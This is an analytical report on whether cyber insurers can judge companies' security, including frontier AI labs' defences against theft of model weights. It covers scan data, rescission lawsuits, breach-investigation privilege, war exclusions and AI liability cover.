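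This is a small gain, and it doesn't show that customer reviews can predict a breach. The data only covered companies in years when they had at least one incident, so the models could learn to predict the types and number of incidents but not whether a company would have one. Guo and colleagues suggest that location may matter because some US states have stricter laws on reporting incidents. If so, the models partly predict which incidents become public.

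*Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) combines visible configuration errors with indicators of armed and political conflict. In Russia and Israel, monthly security incidents closely followed the conflict indicators, and adding them improved the forecasts. Better forecasts are useful to an insurer, but they don't always measure security effort better, because a company whose country goes to war can become a more likely victim without changing anything about its security.

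### How insurers use the scans

Most insurers had adopted scanning before these studies appeared. Of the 34 that Gallagher Re counted in 2023, 32 used scan data in some way, 23 used it in underwriting, and 13 bought it from more than one vendor. Few used it directly to set prices. Some refused applicants with Remote Desktop open to the internet, or reduced the coverage limit for certain losses if a company scored poorly on a particular factor.

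That is a sensible use of a tool that mainly identifies the worst risks. If the data barely separates the other 80 per cent of companies, an insurer has little reason to charge one of them less than another, and most companies would save little on their premiums by improving their scores.

Insurers also scan during the policy, when they otherwise learn little about their customers. If a dangerous new flaw appears, an insurer can look for policyholders with the affected software and warn them. Insurance Business' *Cyber claims increase as Gallagher Re warns of complex settlement challenges* reports that by 2024 more than half of insurers notified customers about critical flaws or ongoing incidents. But even the most effective programmes got an active response from fewer than 25 per cent of customers, according to Gallagher Re.

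A customer's response to a warning may be better evidence of security effort than its rating. The insurer knows when it sent the warning and can scan again a week later to see whether the customer has fixed the flaw. Some customers will have a good reason not to respond, such as a false alarm or a warning that went to the wrong person. A company that ignores several accurate warnings in a year is harder to excuse. None of the studies of scans and claims tested whether such companies make more claims.

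### When attackers change their methods

A factor that predicts claims one year may not do so the next. Botnet infections added nothing in the 2023 study, but Gallagher Re thinks they might have been a valuable sign in 2016 and 2017, when criminals used botnets more often to launch damaging attacks. Between its two studies, mobile app security became more important and open ports less so, possibly because more people were working from home.

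Some predictors become less useful because companies respond to them. By 2023, criminals had begun to break in through Remote Desktop less often, largely because companies had improved their defences. An insurer that kept refusing applicants for this one weakness would screen out fewer bad risks each year. Questionnaire answers also become less predictive once nearly every applicant gives the right one.

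Insurers notice these changes late. The incidents in the Bitsight study took place between 2018 and 2021, and the results came out in October 2022. An insurer that used them for one-year policies starting in January 2023 would have been relying on incidents two to five years older than the attacks it was insuring against. Patching speed has been a more consistent predictor than most factors, since it helped predict claims or incidents in both of Gallagher Re's studies and both of Marsh McLennan's.

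Scans may also become less complete as the internet moves from IPv4, its older numbering system, to IPv6. Vendors can check every IPv4 address in about 45 minutes, but IPv6 has so many addresses that the same search would take more than 300,000 years, according to Gallagher Re. Vendors will have to rely on lists of addresses known to be active, and may miss systems that a company has forgotten. Gallagher Re expects IPv4 to remain the standard for at least another decade, so this will probably happen slowly.

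### AI that finds vulnerabilities

Underwriters began to worry about a faster change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced how well Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Insurance Times (2026) reports that Tracey-Lee Kus, an executive at the insurance broker Aon, said using past claims to predict future ones is "not working". Kus argued that insurers set prices from past claims and sell 12-month policies, but that AI had cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation "from months to minutes".

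Faster attacks could make some scan data more useful, even if they make the old models wrong. Suppose attackers used to need 30 days to exploit a newly published flaw. A company that patched in 10 days and one that patched in 25 would both have been safe, so the difference would not have shown up in claims. If attackers now need one day, the first company is exposed for 9 days and the second for 24. Patching speed might then help predict claims among the 80 per cent of companies that were hard to distinguish with Gallagher Re's model. An insurer would need new claims data to know how much weight to give patching speed.

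Patching quickly wouldn't protect a company from a flaw that only the attacker knows about, because there would be no patch to install. A scan could show at most which companies run the affected software, and careful companies are as likely to run it as careless ones.

Tristan Fletcher, who runs a company that insures against changes in commodity prices, raised a related concern with Insurance Times. Insurers rely on their customers' losses being at least partly independent. If AI finds a flaw in software that thousands of customers use, many could make claims at once. Scan data can help an insurer estimate how many. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, and within a day Gallagher Re had used scan data to show insurers which industries were most exposed. But the data showed which companies depended on CrowdStrike and didn't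 measure how carefully they protected themselves.

AI may also increase the number of weaknesses that external scans can detect. Jason Hart of the cyber insurer CFC told Insurance Times that companies were using AI to build software quickly and putting it in the cloud with "a lot of ports open". Open ports were a less important predictor of claims in Gallagher Re's second study than in its first, but they may become more important again if Hart is right.

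*Mythos Myths* (Sclafane, 2026) reports that Jim Williamson, an insurance chief executive, thinks defenders have the advantage over attackers and that the media tends to exaggerate such threats. Microsoft, Google and Amazon were among the companies that could use the model early to fix their software, which gave defenders a head start. But their customers still have to install the fixes, and a surge of new patches would be hardest for companies that were already slow to install them.

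Insurers' prices have not so far reflected warnings about AI cyber risk. In September 2026, *AI misuse cases give cyber underwriters a pricing problem* (Rosanes, 2026) described evidence from Anthropic that attacks were becoming cheaper to carry out at a time when premiums were already under pressure. A month later, *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026) reported that premiums were still falling, despite warnings about Mythos from the head of JPMorgan.

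Falling prices could mean that insurers agree with Williamson, or that each insurer fears losing customers to rivals if it raises prices first. Claims on policies sold in 2026 should help settle the question, but many of those policies run well into 2027, and large claims can take much longer to resolve.

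## What lawsuits and breach investigations reveal

An external scan can't check most of a company's answers on its application form, but the investigation after a serious attack may show whether they were true. If an answer was false, the insurer may ask a court to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from its start. If the court agrees, the insurer normally returns the premium and pays for no losses, not even those unrelated to the false answer.

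An insurer can void a policy even if the company made an honest mistake about an important safeguard. In Illinois, as in most states, it can do so if the applicant meant to deceive it or if the false answer materially affected the risk it accepted, according to *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*, the law firm Taft's advice to businesses.

### Travelers and the missing authentication

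In March 2022 the chief executive of International Control Services (ICS), an Illinois electronics manufacturer with 150 employees, signed the forms for a cyber policy from the insurer Travelers. ICS disclosed that it had suffered a ransomware attack in December 2020, when hackers used an administrator's username and password, and said it had since improved its security. It also gave Travelers a separate signed statement about multi-factor authentication (MFA). According to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS claimed to require MFA for email, remote access to its network, and access to its servers and other equipment.

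Travelers sold ICS $1 million of cover starting on April 4, and ransomware hit ICS again in May. Travelers said it first learned during the investigation that ICS used MFA only to protect its firewall (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). On July 6, Travelers sued to rescind the policy, in what may have been one of the first lawsuits of its kind.

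The case ended within two months. On August 26 the two companies jointly asked the court to rescind the policy, with each side paying its own costs (Insurance Journal, 2022). The court's order of August 30 followed this agreement, according to Bortnick and Meer's *Practical Implications of Travelers v. ICS for Cyber Insurance Brokers*. No judge or jury decided whether ICS's answers were false.

In Taft's view, Travelers might have struggled at trial. ICS said on the application that it required MFA for "administrative or privileged access", but the question didn't mention servers. The separate statement did mention them, but ICS could have argued that needing a security badge to enter the server room and a password to log in counts as two factors. ICS had also certified its answers only to the best of the signer's knowledge and belief, so Travelers might have had to prove that the signer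 knew they were wrong.

Travelers had good reason to check before the sale, because the 2020 attackers had got in with an administrator's password, and MFA makes such break-ins harder. It could have asked for a report from ICS's login system showing which administrator accounts required a second factor. It apparently relied on the signed forms instead. Once it had a claim to pay, it found the gap within about two months.

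### Columbia Casualty and the open file server

Cottage Health, a network of hospitals in Southern California, had a policy from Columbia Casualty that began on October 1, 2013 and covered privacy claims of up to $10 million. Cottage's application included a "Risk Control Self Assessment", and Columbia later quoted ten of the answers in court, all of them "yes". According to a lawsuit by patients, the records of about 32,500 people were open to anyone on the internet from October 8, a week into the policy, until December 2.

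Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016) gives the insurer's side of the story. These are some of the contradictions that Columbia alleged:

| What Cottage said it did | What Columbia said it found |
|---|---|
| Replaced factory default settings | Default settings that allowed anonymous access, unchanged since the server's operating system was new |
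| Checked for security patches weekly and installed them within 30 days | Software so old that patches for it no longer existed |
| Reassessed its security risks at least once a year | No regular risk assessments, and a review of security policies only every three years |
| Had a way to detect unauthorised access | No vulnerability scanner |
| Audited outside suppliers every year and made sure they could pay for a breach | A supplier with too little money or insurance to contribute, and no evidence of audits |

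Cottage could have lacked a vulnerability scanner and still had a way to detect unauthorised access, because a scanner looks for weaknesses rather than intruders. The default settings are a clearer contradiction, and Columbia blamed them for the breach.

Columbia heard about the breach on December 3, 2013. In February 2014, based on what the patients' lawyers had alleged, it warned Cottage that it might refuse to pay. Its own investigation went on to find more problems. It still funded a $4.125 million settlement with the patients, but reserved the right to ask for the money back. Including the costs of responding to the breach and defending the lawsuit, it spent more than $5.1 million.

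In May 2015 Columbia sued Cottage for reimbursement. In Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2015), it relied on an exclusion for losses involving any failure to "continuously implement" the safeguards described in the application. This clause also applies to a company that answers truthfully and later lets its security slip, so it addresses moral hazard as well as false answers. But companies buy cyber insurance partly to cover their own lapses, and a literal reading would remove much of that cover. (The policy made some exceptions, such as for an employee who negligently bypassed a safeguard.)

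The court dismissed the suit in July 2015 because the policy required the two sides to try mediation or arbitration first. Mediation failed in February 2016, and Columbia sued again in May, this time also asking for rescission. It is unclear how the second suit ended.

Columbia told the court that it had relied on Cottage's answers, and it described no check of its own before the sale. An external scan might have found the problem, since a server open to anyone on the internet is one of the easier weaknesses to detect from outside. At ICS, the gap was mostly inside the network, where an external scan couldn't have detected it. But if Columbia had inspected Cottage and missed the server, it would have had more trouble arguing that it had relied on the form. The possibility of rescission may therefore give insurers a slight reason not to inspect applicants.

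### Whether rescission can replace inspection

Rescission could deter false answers, much like the post-breach audits that Panda and colleagues modelled, but only if companies expect to lose more from it than they save by lying. Suppose a company with $1 million of cover falsely claims to use MFA everywhere. Each year it has a 4 per cent chance of an attack that would use up its cover, and after an attack there is a one-in-four chance that the insurer discovers the false answer and rescinds. On average, the lie costs the company 4 per cent × 25 per cent × $1 million, or $10,000 a year. If proper MFA would cost $30,000 a year, the threat of rescission won't persuade the company to install it. If the insurer always found out, lying would cost an average of $40,000 a year, so the company would save money by installing MFA.

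Even then, it would work only on people who knew that their answer was false. Bortnick and Meer warn that many chief executives may not fully understand the questions on these forms. Companies can also be wrong about what their suppliers have done. In September 2025 a unit of the insurer Chubb sued two suppliers of CoWorx, a staffing company, after paying more than $500,000 over a ransomware attack. Bloomberg Government's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) reports that the insurer alleges one supplier never set up MFA for network logins, although its contract required it. If that is true, CoWorx could have told its insurer in good faith that it had MFA. The insurer could try to recover its money by suing the suppliers, without taking cover away from a customer.

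Like audits after a breach, the threat also leaves most false answers undetected, because few companies have a breach in any one year. The chance of discovery could be even lower for a frontier lab. Spies who copied a lab's model weights would try to leave no trace, and without a claim nobody would have a reason to compare the lab's answers with its real defences.

Recent rulings from outside cyber insurance suggest that rescission is easier when the false answer concerns a plain fact. Simpson Thacher's *Insurer Entitled to Rescission of Policy Based on Material Misrepresentations* (2025) reports that an Illinois court let the insurer Berkley rescind a policy it had sold to Call One. Mondaq's *Renewal Omission Proves Costly*, which appears to describe the same ruling, explains that the policyholder had failed to disclose an audit when it renewed. Less than a year before the renewal, its chief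 financial officer had waived a time limit on legal claims at the City of Chicago's request, which made it hard for the company to argue that it didn't expect a claim. Whether a finance chief signed a document is less open to argument than whether a company "requires MFA". Even so, the ruling came about six years after Call One asked Berkley to pay. Mealey's *Insurer’s Rescission Bid Denied In Coverage Dispute As To Underlying Litigation* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York refused to let an insurer rescind policies because the application contained no misrepresentation.

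Insurers also have commercial reasons to rescind sparingly. Companies buy cyber insurance to be paid after an attack, so brokers would probably hesitate to recommend an insurer known for searching old application forms for grounds to rescind. Lawsuits like Travelers' seem to be rare, so it is hard to say how many customers such an insurer would lose.

Insurers rarely sue over false answers on applications, but such answers may still be common. An insurer will usually sue only if it faces a large claim, finds a false answer and can't settle quietly. Whether it finds a false answer depends on the breach investigation, which the policyholder's lawyers often control.

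### How lawyers direct a breach investigation

For their study of legal privilege, Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators. They spoke to lawyers at 70 per cent of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers. Early discussions suggested that recording the calls would put people off, so the researchers took notes instead and later sent participants a summary to check. Interviews like these are better at showing how a practice works than how common it is.

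The lawyers worry mainly that people may sue the client after a breach. In a US lawsuit, the other side can demand relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. A related rule, work-product immunity, protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare for a lawsuit. Both can extend to investigators whom a lawyer hires. A report that the client commissioned for its own engineers would be much harder to protect.

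Hiring investigators through a lawyer doesn't always work either. After a 2019 breach exposed the data of 100 million Capital One customers, the bank and its law firm hired the security company Mandiant, which wrote a report on how the attack had happened and which defences had failed. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without a lawsuit. One lawyer told the researchers that about three-quarters of the lawyer's own cases had produced a written report before this ruling, and that a quarter or fewer did now.

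As a further precaution, many lawyers prefer investigators who have never worked for the client, because a court is then more likely to see the work as legal help. These investigators have to learn the client's network in the middle of an emergency. Some lawyers also insist on being copied into every email between the investigators and the client. Most limit strategic discussions to a few decision-makers, so the technical staff who know the systems best may have to leave a call once they have answered a question. Investigators have little reason to object because they depend on law firms for work, and one described the lawyer as "the most important client".

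Lawyers worry particularly about written recommendations. One lawyer gave the example of a report with nine recommendations, of which the client adopts three. If one of the other six would have stopped the next attack, the report could help someone prove the client was negligent.

Schwarcz and colleagues think lawyers put too much weight on this risk. Most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and few lawsuits reach the exchange of documents. They also suspect that some law firms emphasise confidentiality because it keeps them in charge of the response. But a client that has embarrassing failures and faces a lawsuit may still be safer in court with nothing in writing.

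### What insurers don't find out

Because so little is written down, insurers rely on second-hand accounts, which one insurer compared to "a game of telephone". They may not learn which safeguard failed, which contributes to claims being poorly classified. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter rebuilt the company's ransomware model from personal understanding and "not from real data".

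The reports that investigators do write can also be misleading, because lawyers are more willing to allow one when the client had good security. Suppose that 100 companies suffer a breach, and 80 of them lacked MFA. Lawyers allow reports on 4 of those 80 companies and on 10 of the 20 that had MFA. An insurer that read all 14 reports might conclude that MFA does little good.

The threat of rescission probably makes insurers' information worse. Some lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they withheld documents partly because an insurer could use them to refuse a claim or raise the premium. A company that gave false answers has the most to hide, so its insurer is especially unlikely to see a full report. One insurer waited until it had paid a claim before asking what had gone wrong, hoping clients would speak more freely. Clients often still held back, even though the insurer sometimes refused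 to renew their policies as a result.

Insurers could demand a written report before paying, but many fear losing business. They also usually cover the costs if someone sues the policyholder, so a report that helped the other side would hurt them too. Some wouldn't know how to use a forensic report. A few had begun to push harder. One foreign insurer refused to pay until it saw the report. Another insurer had drafted a policy that required customers to hand over everything their investigators wrote, though such a clause achieves little if the lawyer tells the investigators to write nothing.

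The payment card industry has stricter rules, which require a certified investigator to examine a breach of card data and share the findings with the industry's standards council. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new legal privilege that would let any company show its breach report to an insurer without having to give it to people who sue. In return, companies would have to disclose certain facts about the breach. Insurers could then make a written report a condition of payment, although they told the researchers that this would depend on their market power and on whether their rivals did the same.

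## What policies exclude and what AI companies can buy

Insurers investigate most closely when their own money is at risk. The breach of a frontier lab that should worry outsiders most is a foreign intelligence service copying the model weights. Whether an insurer would lose money on that breach depends on the policy's exclusion for attacks by states and whether the policy pays for the value of copied information.

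### Merck and the war exclusion

The 2017 NotPetya attack, which the US and British governments blamed on the Russian military, spread from a Ukrainian accounting program and disabled more than 40,000 computers at Merck. Merck's property insurers refused to pay for the $1.4 billion loss because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government, in peace or in war.

A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeal court agreed in May 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action, so it did not apply to an attack on an accounting software company's customers, even if a government was responsible. Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's supreme court could hear the case. About $700 million had been at stake in the appeal.

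Insurers had barely changed the clause in decades, and US courts usually read an unclear exclusion in the policyholder's favour. The ruling was about property insurance, so it didn't decide how courts should read cyber policies. But an article on JD Supra, which publishes legal analysis by law firms, connects it to a wider concern that unclear war exclusions in cyber policies are risky for both insurers and customers.

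Insurers worry about state attacks mainly because one attack can hit many customers at once. The broker Howden, in *State-sponsored Cyber Attacks*, traces this concern to NotPetya. Suppose an insurer has 5,000 customers, each with a 2 per cent chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the claims are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $130 million. A single attack that hit one customer in five would cost it $1 billion. An insurer could survive many separate thefts by spies more easily than one attack like NotPetya, and most of the newer exclusions reflect this.

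### Which state attacks the clauses exclude

In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a market in which groups called syndicates sell insurance, told its syndicates to exclude some state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies from 31 March 2023. At a minimum, a policy had to exclude war and state-backed attacks that significantly impaired a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. It also had to make clear whether the exclusion applied to computers outside that country, and how the insurer and policyholder would decide which state was responsible. Law firms often summarised these requirements too broadly, as a ban on covering any state-backed attack. Examples include Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) and Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions*.

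*State backed cyber attack wordings* (Lloyd's, 2024) sorts the clauses in use into seven types. The table shows how three types that are still permitted would apply to attacks on an American company, assuming a state is behind each attack.

| Attack | Type 1: all state attacks | Type 2: war and significant impairment | Type 3: as Type 2, but only inside the impaired country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies copy files and nothing stops working | Depends on how the clause defines an attack | Probably not excluded | Probably not excluded |
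| Malware destroys one company's data | Excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Malware cripples another country and spreads to the company's American computers | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Malware cripples the United States, including the company | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A state attacks the company as part of a war | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

Another permitted clause has a stricter threshold for significant impairment, with tests for a broad effect on infrastructure and a state's use of force in response. Since January 2025, syndicates that want to cover cyberattacks in a conventional war have had to do so explicitly, for example through a separate product.

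Merck's American losses from NotPetya would be hard to place in the table. If NotPetya significantly impaired Ukraine, a Type 2 clause would exclude the losses but a Type 3 clause would not. However, Russia was already fighting in eastern Ukraine through its proxies, so an insurer could argue that the attack was part of a war, which both clauses exclude. The March 2026 attack on the medical equipment maker Stryker hit a single manufacturer. Even if an insurer could prove that a state had ordered such an attack, late deliveries to some hospitals would probably not be severe enough to impair a whole country.

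Whether a clause excludes espionage depends largely on how it defines an attack. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the syndicates' managers, published its first model clauses in 2021. They applied when a state used computers to disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information. Spies who only copied a lab's weights would have done none of these things, so even the strictest clause arguably did not exclude the theft. Revised versions in 2023 added copying to the list.

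A Type 2 or Type 3 clause might still exclude the theft if the theft significantly impaired the security capabilities of the United States. An insurer could argue this if the stolen model were good at finding flaws in military software. The argument would be difficult to make, because the theft would give the thief a new capability without taking one away from the United States. No court seems to have ruled on the point.

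### Proving that a state was responsible

An insurer that relies on one of these exclusions must show that a state was behind the attack. Mallesons says that attribution is "fraught with technical and definitional problems" and that the insurer bears the burden of proof if no government has named a culprit. Under the 2021 model clauses, the first consideration was whether the government of the country where the affected computers are had attributed the attack to a state. The 2023 versions let the insurer and the customer consider any objectively reasonable evidence, which may include an official statement.

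The US and British governments took about eight months to publicly blame Russia for NotPetya, which had caused visible damage. They might never comment on a secret theft from an AI lab, because doing so could reveal how their intelligence services learned of it.

An insurer with a Type 1 clause may therefore still have to pay for some state attacks. If it can prove attribution for half of them, it will pay the insured costs of the other half, so it has some reason to care how well a customer resists skilled attackers. But after a breach, the exclusion gives the insurer more reason to find out who the attackers were than which safeguard failed, because identifying the attackers could save it the whole claim, while learning about the safeguard mostly helps it with later customers. The exclusion also gives the policyholder's lawyers another reason to keep the investigators' findings out of writing.

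A large customer may be able to negotiate a narrower exclusion. DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) says some Lloyd's syndicates considered the 2022 rule uncompetitive because other insurers didn't have to follow it. Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the Lloyd's exclusion, according to Clifford Chance. *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, by another law firm, says insurers have since adopted many different versions. The clauses in the frontier labs' policies are not public.

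### What a policy pays when someone copies a secret

Even without an exclusion, an insurer pays only for the kinds of loss listed in the policy. Suppose that spies copy a lab's model weights without disturbing its systems, and the lab finds out six months later. A typical cyber policy would cover little of the damage:

| Part of the policy | What it might pay |
|---|---|
| Investigators and lawyers | The cost of finding out what happened, perhaps a few million dollars |
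| Data recovery | Little or nothing, because the lab still has the weights |
| Lost income | Nothing, unless the lab has to shut systems down to remove the intruders |
| Extortion | Nothing, because the spies make no demand |
| Letters to customers | Nothing, unless the spies also took personal data |
| Claims by other people | Possibly something, depending on who sues and what the policy excludes |

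The lab's main loss is that someone else now has its model, and none of these items covers that. Some policies exclude it explicitly. Beazley's Breach Response policy pays to restore data, but its definition of recovery costs leaves out lost profits, royalties and market share related to the data, specifically including trade secrets. Similar limits are common in cyber insurance. An insurer can check an invoice for restoring a database, but it would struggle to work out how many customers a lab lost because a foreign competitor had studied its model.

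The insurer therefore gains little from preventing the theft. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that spies copy a lab's weights and the lab finds out. The theft would cost the lab $500 million in lost business, which the policy doesn't cover, and $4 million in expenses, which it does. A security programme that halved the chance would save the lab an average of $12.5 million a year and the insurer $100,000. An insurer that cared only about its own claims wouldn't spend $200,000 a year checking that the programme worked, although the check would be cheap for the lab. The insurer's calculation also excludes any harm the stolen model might do to the public, unless someone can successfully sue the lab for it.

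Criminals are more likely to cause a claim. A gang that copied the weights might demand money not to publish them, or encrypt the lab's systems as well. The insurer could then have to cover a ransom, lost income and the cost of restoring data. An insurer that examined a lab closely would therefore have most reason to check its defences against criminals, roughly the defences at SL3 and below on RAND's scale.

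An insurer could in principle cover the weights themselves. Insurers of fine art often agree on a painting's value in advance to avoid arguing about it after a theft. An insurer and a lab could likewise agree on a payment of, say, $100 million if someone copied the weights. The insurer would then have a strong reason to inspect the lab's defences, provided the policy didn't exclude theft by states, which are among the most likely thieves. But unlike a stolen painting, a copied file isn't missing, and the lab would control most of the evidence that it had been copied. The insurer would therefore have to trust the lab's account both before and after the theft.

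### Insurance for harm that AI does

Most of what is publicly known about frontier labs' insurance concerns lawsuits over their products, such as claims that a chatbot gave dangerous advice or that a lab trained its model on copyrighted books. These claims usually fall under professional or general liability insurance, not cyber insurance, and an insurer can assess the risk without knowing whether the lab could keep out a spy.

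*Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* gives the best-known figure, from October 2025. It quotes people familiar with the policy as saying that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks with help from the broker Aon. Another person said the figure was much lower. Semafor also reported the dispute but called Aon an insurer, whereas a broker arranges cover and doesn't normally pay claims. The $300 million is therefore uncertain, and because it is for AI liability, it doesn't show how much cyber insurance OpenAI has.

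All the sources agreed that the amount was far below OpenAI's possible losses from lawsuits. For comparison, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, the largest copyright settlement in history according to EconoFact. Cover of $300 million would have paid a fifth of that. Semafor, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic would pay some of the settlement from its own funds.

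Kevin Kalinich, Aon's head of cyber risk, said in the same report that insurers don't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. They can't afford what he called "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". As with NotPetya, many policyholders could have losses at once, because one model could make the same mistake at thousands of businesses.

Semafor compares this with the early cyber market, where insurers lacked historical data, suffered massive losses in the 2010s, and then raised premiums and narrowed their cover. The comparison is only partly right, because US loss ratios didn't rise sharply until 2020. Early cyber insurers could make money despite knowing little, partly because few of their customers, unlike frontier labs, could cause a billion-dollar claim.

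Insurers usually share a risk as large as $300 million, which weakens each insurer's incentive to inspect. Suppose 20 insurers each take $15 million of the risk, with a 2 per cent chance a year of losing the full amount, and a $1 million inspection leads the lab to make changes that cut this chance by a quarter. Together the insurers save an average of $1.5 million a year, but each saves only $75,000. They could split the cost, though each would prefer to read the results of an inspection the others paid for.

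### Exclusions for AI

Insurers have also begun to exclude AI from policies that never mentioned it. Without an exclusion, an insurer might have to pay under an ordinary liability policy when a company's chatbot defames someone, even though it never considered chatbots when it set the price. Late in 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators to allow exclusions for AI. AIG said it had no plans to use them yet. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard forms for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude more AI risk.

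A state regulator's approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, and many large companies buy insurance outside the admitted market. The number of approved forms is therefore a poor measure of how many companies have lost cover. The exclusions matter more at first to the businesses that use AI than to the few that develop it, because a frontier lab's insurer already knows that it is insuring AI.

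*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes part of the problem to missing data about how often AI causes losses and how large they are. It proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on one for aviation safety. It also recommends that the NAIC convene state and federal officials before insurers write a second generation of exclusions. It suggests that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses, like the one for nuclear power.

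A database would help insurers price coverage for common mistakes, such as wrong advice from a customer service chatbot. It would help less with the theft of model weights, because labs may not notice a theft, and those they do notice would be too few for reliable statistics.

Some companies see the exclusions as an opportunity. A blog post from LawAI lists the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch among the start-ups that help insurers price AI risk or offer separate AI cover. The post's author works for the first of these and so has an interest in the market's growth, but warns that outside verification could "devolve into box-ticking exercises". An insurer that sells separate AI cover has good reason to test how a model behaves, but it would need to examine the lab's internal network only if it also had to pay for what someone did with a stolen copy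 of the model.

A lab with both cyber and AI liability insurance could still have no cover for harm done with its stolen model weights. Suppose a criminal uses the weights to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the lab for failing to protect the weights. The cyber insurer might argue that an AI model caused the harm, while the AI liability insurer might argue that a breach of the lab's security did. If the exclusions in both policies supported these arguments, neither insurer would pay, and neither would have much reason to check the lab's defences beforehand.

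### What Anthropic told its investors

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document that US companies must submit before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes in *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reports that the company also warns its current insurance may not provide "sufficient coverage".

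Companies list nearly everything that could go wrong in these filings, partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned. The passage therefore isn't evidence that an insurer examined Anthropic and turned it down. It also concerns catastrophes caused by AI, such as help with dangerous weapons, rather than the cost of an ordinary breach. The mention of expertise still matters, because insurers that lack money can share a risk or buy reinsurance, but neither helps much if none of them understands the risk. If Anthropic is right about the industry's expertise, an insurer's willingness to sell it a policy is weak evidence that the insurer has judged Anthropic's safety well.

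*Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) also reports from the filing that Anthropic's insurance didn't cover the full copyright settlement. The company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. The cost of its directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when people sue a company's leaders, is rising. The limits and premiums of the labs' cyber policies are not public, and neither are the questions underwriters asked before selling them.

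Insurers may also have less influence over a company this large. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day. The $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly bought would equal a little over three days of that revenue. A haulage company like Calder Freight might accept an insurer's demand for better security because one ransomware attack could ruin it. A frontier lab could refuse and go without the policy, unless its customers or investors insisted on it.

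A lab would find directors' and officers' insurance harder to give up than cyber insurance, because few people want to sit on the board of a large public company without it. An insurer could also lose more from a theft of model weights under this insurance than under a cyber policy. If the lab is publicly traded, news of a theft could sharply lower its share price, and shareholders could sue the directors for exaggerating the lab's security. The insurer might then owe far more than the cost of an investigation, whether the thief was a criminal or a state. But W. R. Berkley designed its AI exclusion for directors' and officers' policies, among others, and a broad exclusion of that kind could free the insurer from these losses too.

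## Whether an insurer could see a lab's defences against states

Even if an insurer had enough money at stake to study a frontier lab properly, and the lab agreed to give it access, the insurer would still have to work out how a state might copy the lab's model weights and whether the lab could stop it. Ordinary cyber insurance is poor preparation for this, because most of what insurers know comes from attacks by criminals.

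### How a state could reach the weights

The top tier of attackers on RAND's scale consists of the most capable states pursuing their highest priorities. Each operation can have its own team, which tailors its research and methods to a single target. Published figures give some idea of the resources behind these teams. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers.

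A state has also paid for many of its tools before it chooses a target, and it can reuse them for far less than they first cost. RAND therefore warns against assuming that, if a way to break into computers through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to find or buy, a lab is safe from anyone unwilling to spend that much.

RAND listed 38 routes to a lab's weights, drawing on interviews with 32 experts and published records of attacks. Attackers have already used the great majority of these routes. Four kinds are especially useful to a state. It can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get its own agent hired. It can tamper with software or equipment that the lab buys, or break into a supplier. It can get physical access to a computer, perhaps by having a cleaner plug in something like a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of the device. And it can use software flaws that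 the maker doesn't know about.

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and what criminals can do, and they generally thought insiders were a serious risk. They disagreed much more about suppliers, break-ins and the most capable states. By RAND's scores, eight of the 38 routes are probably out of reach for criminals but open to states. An insurer would find few examples of these eight in other companies' claims, however many companies it covered.

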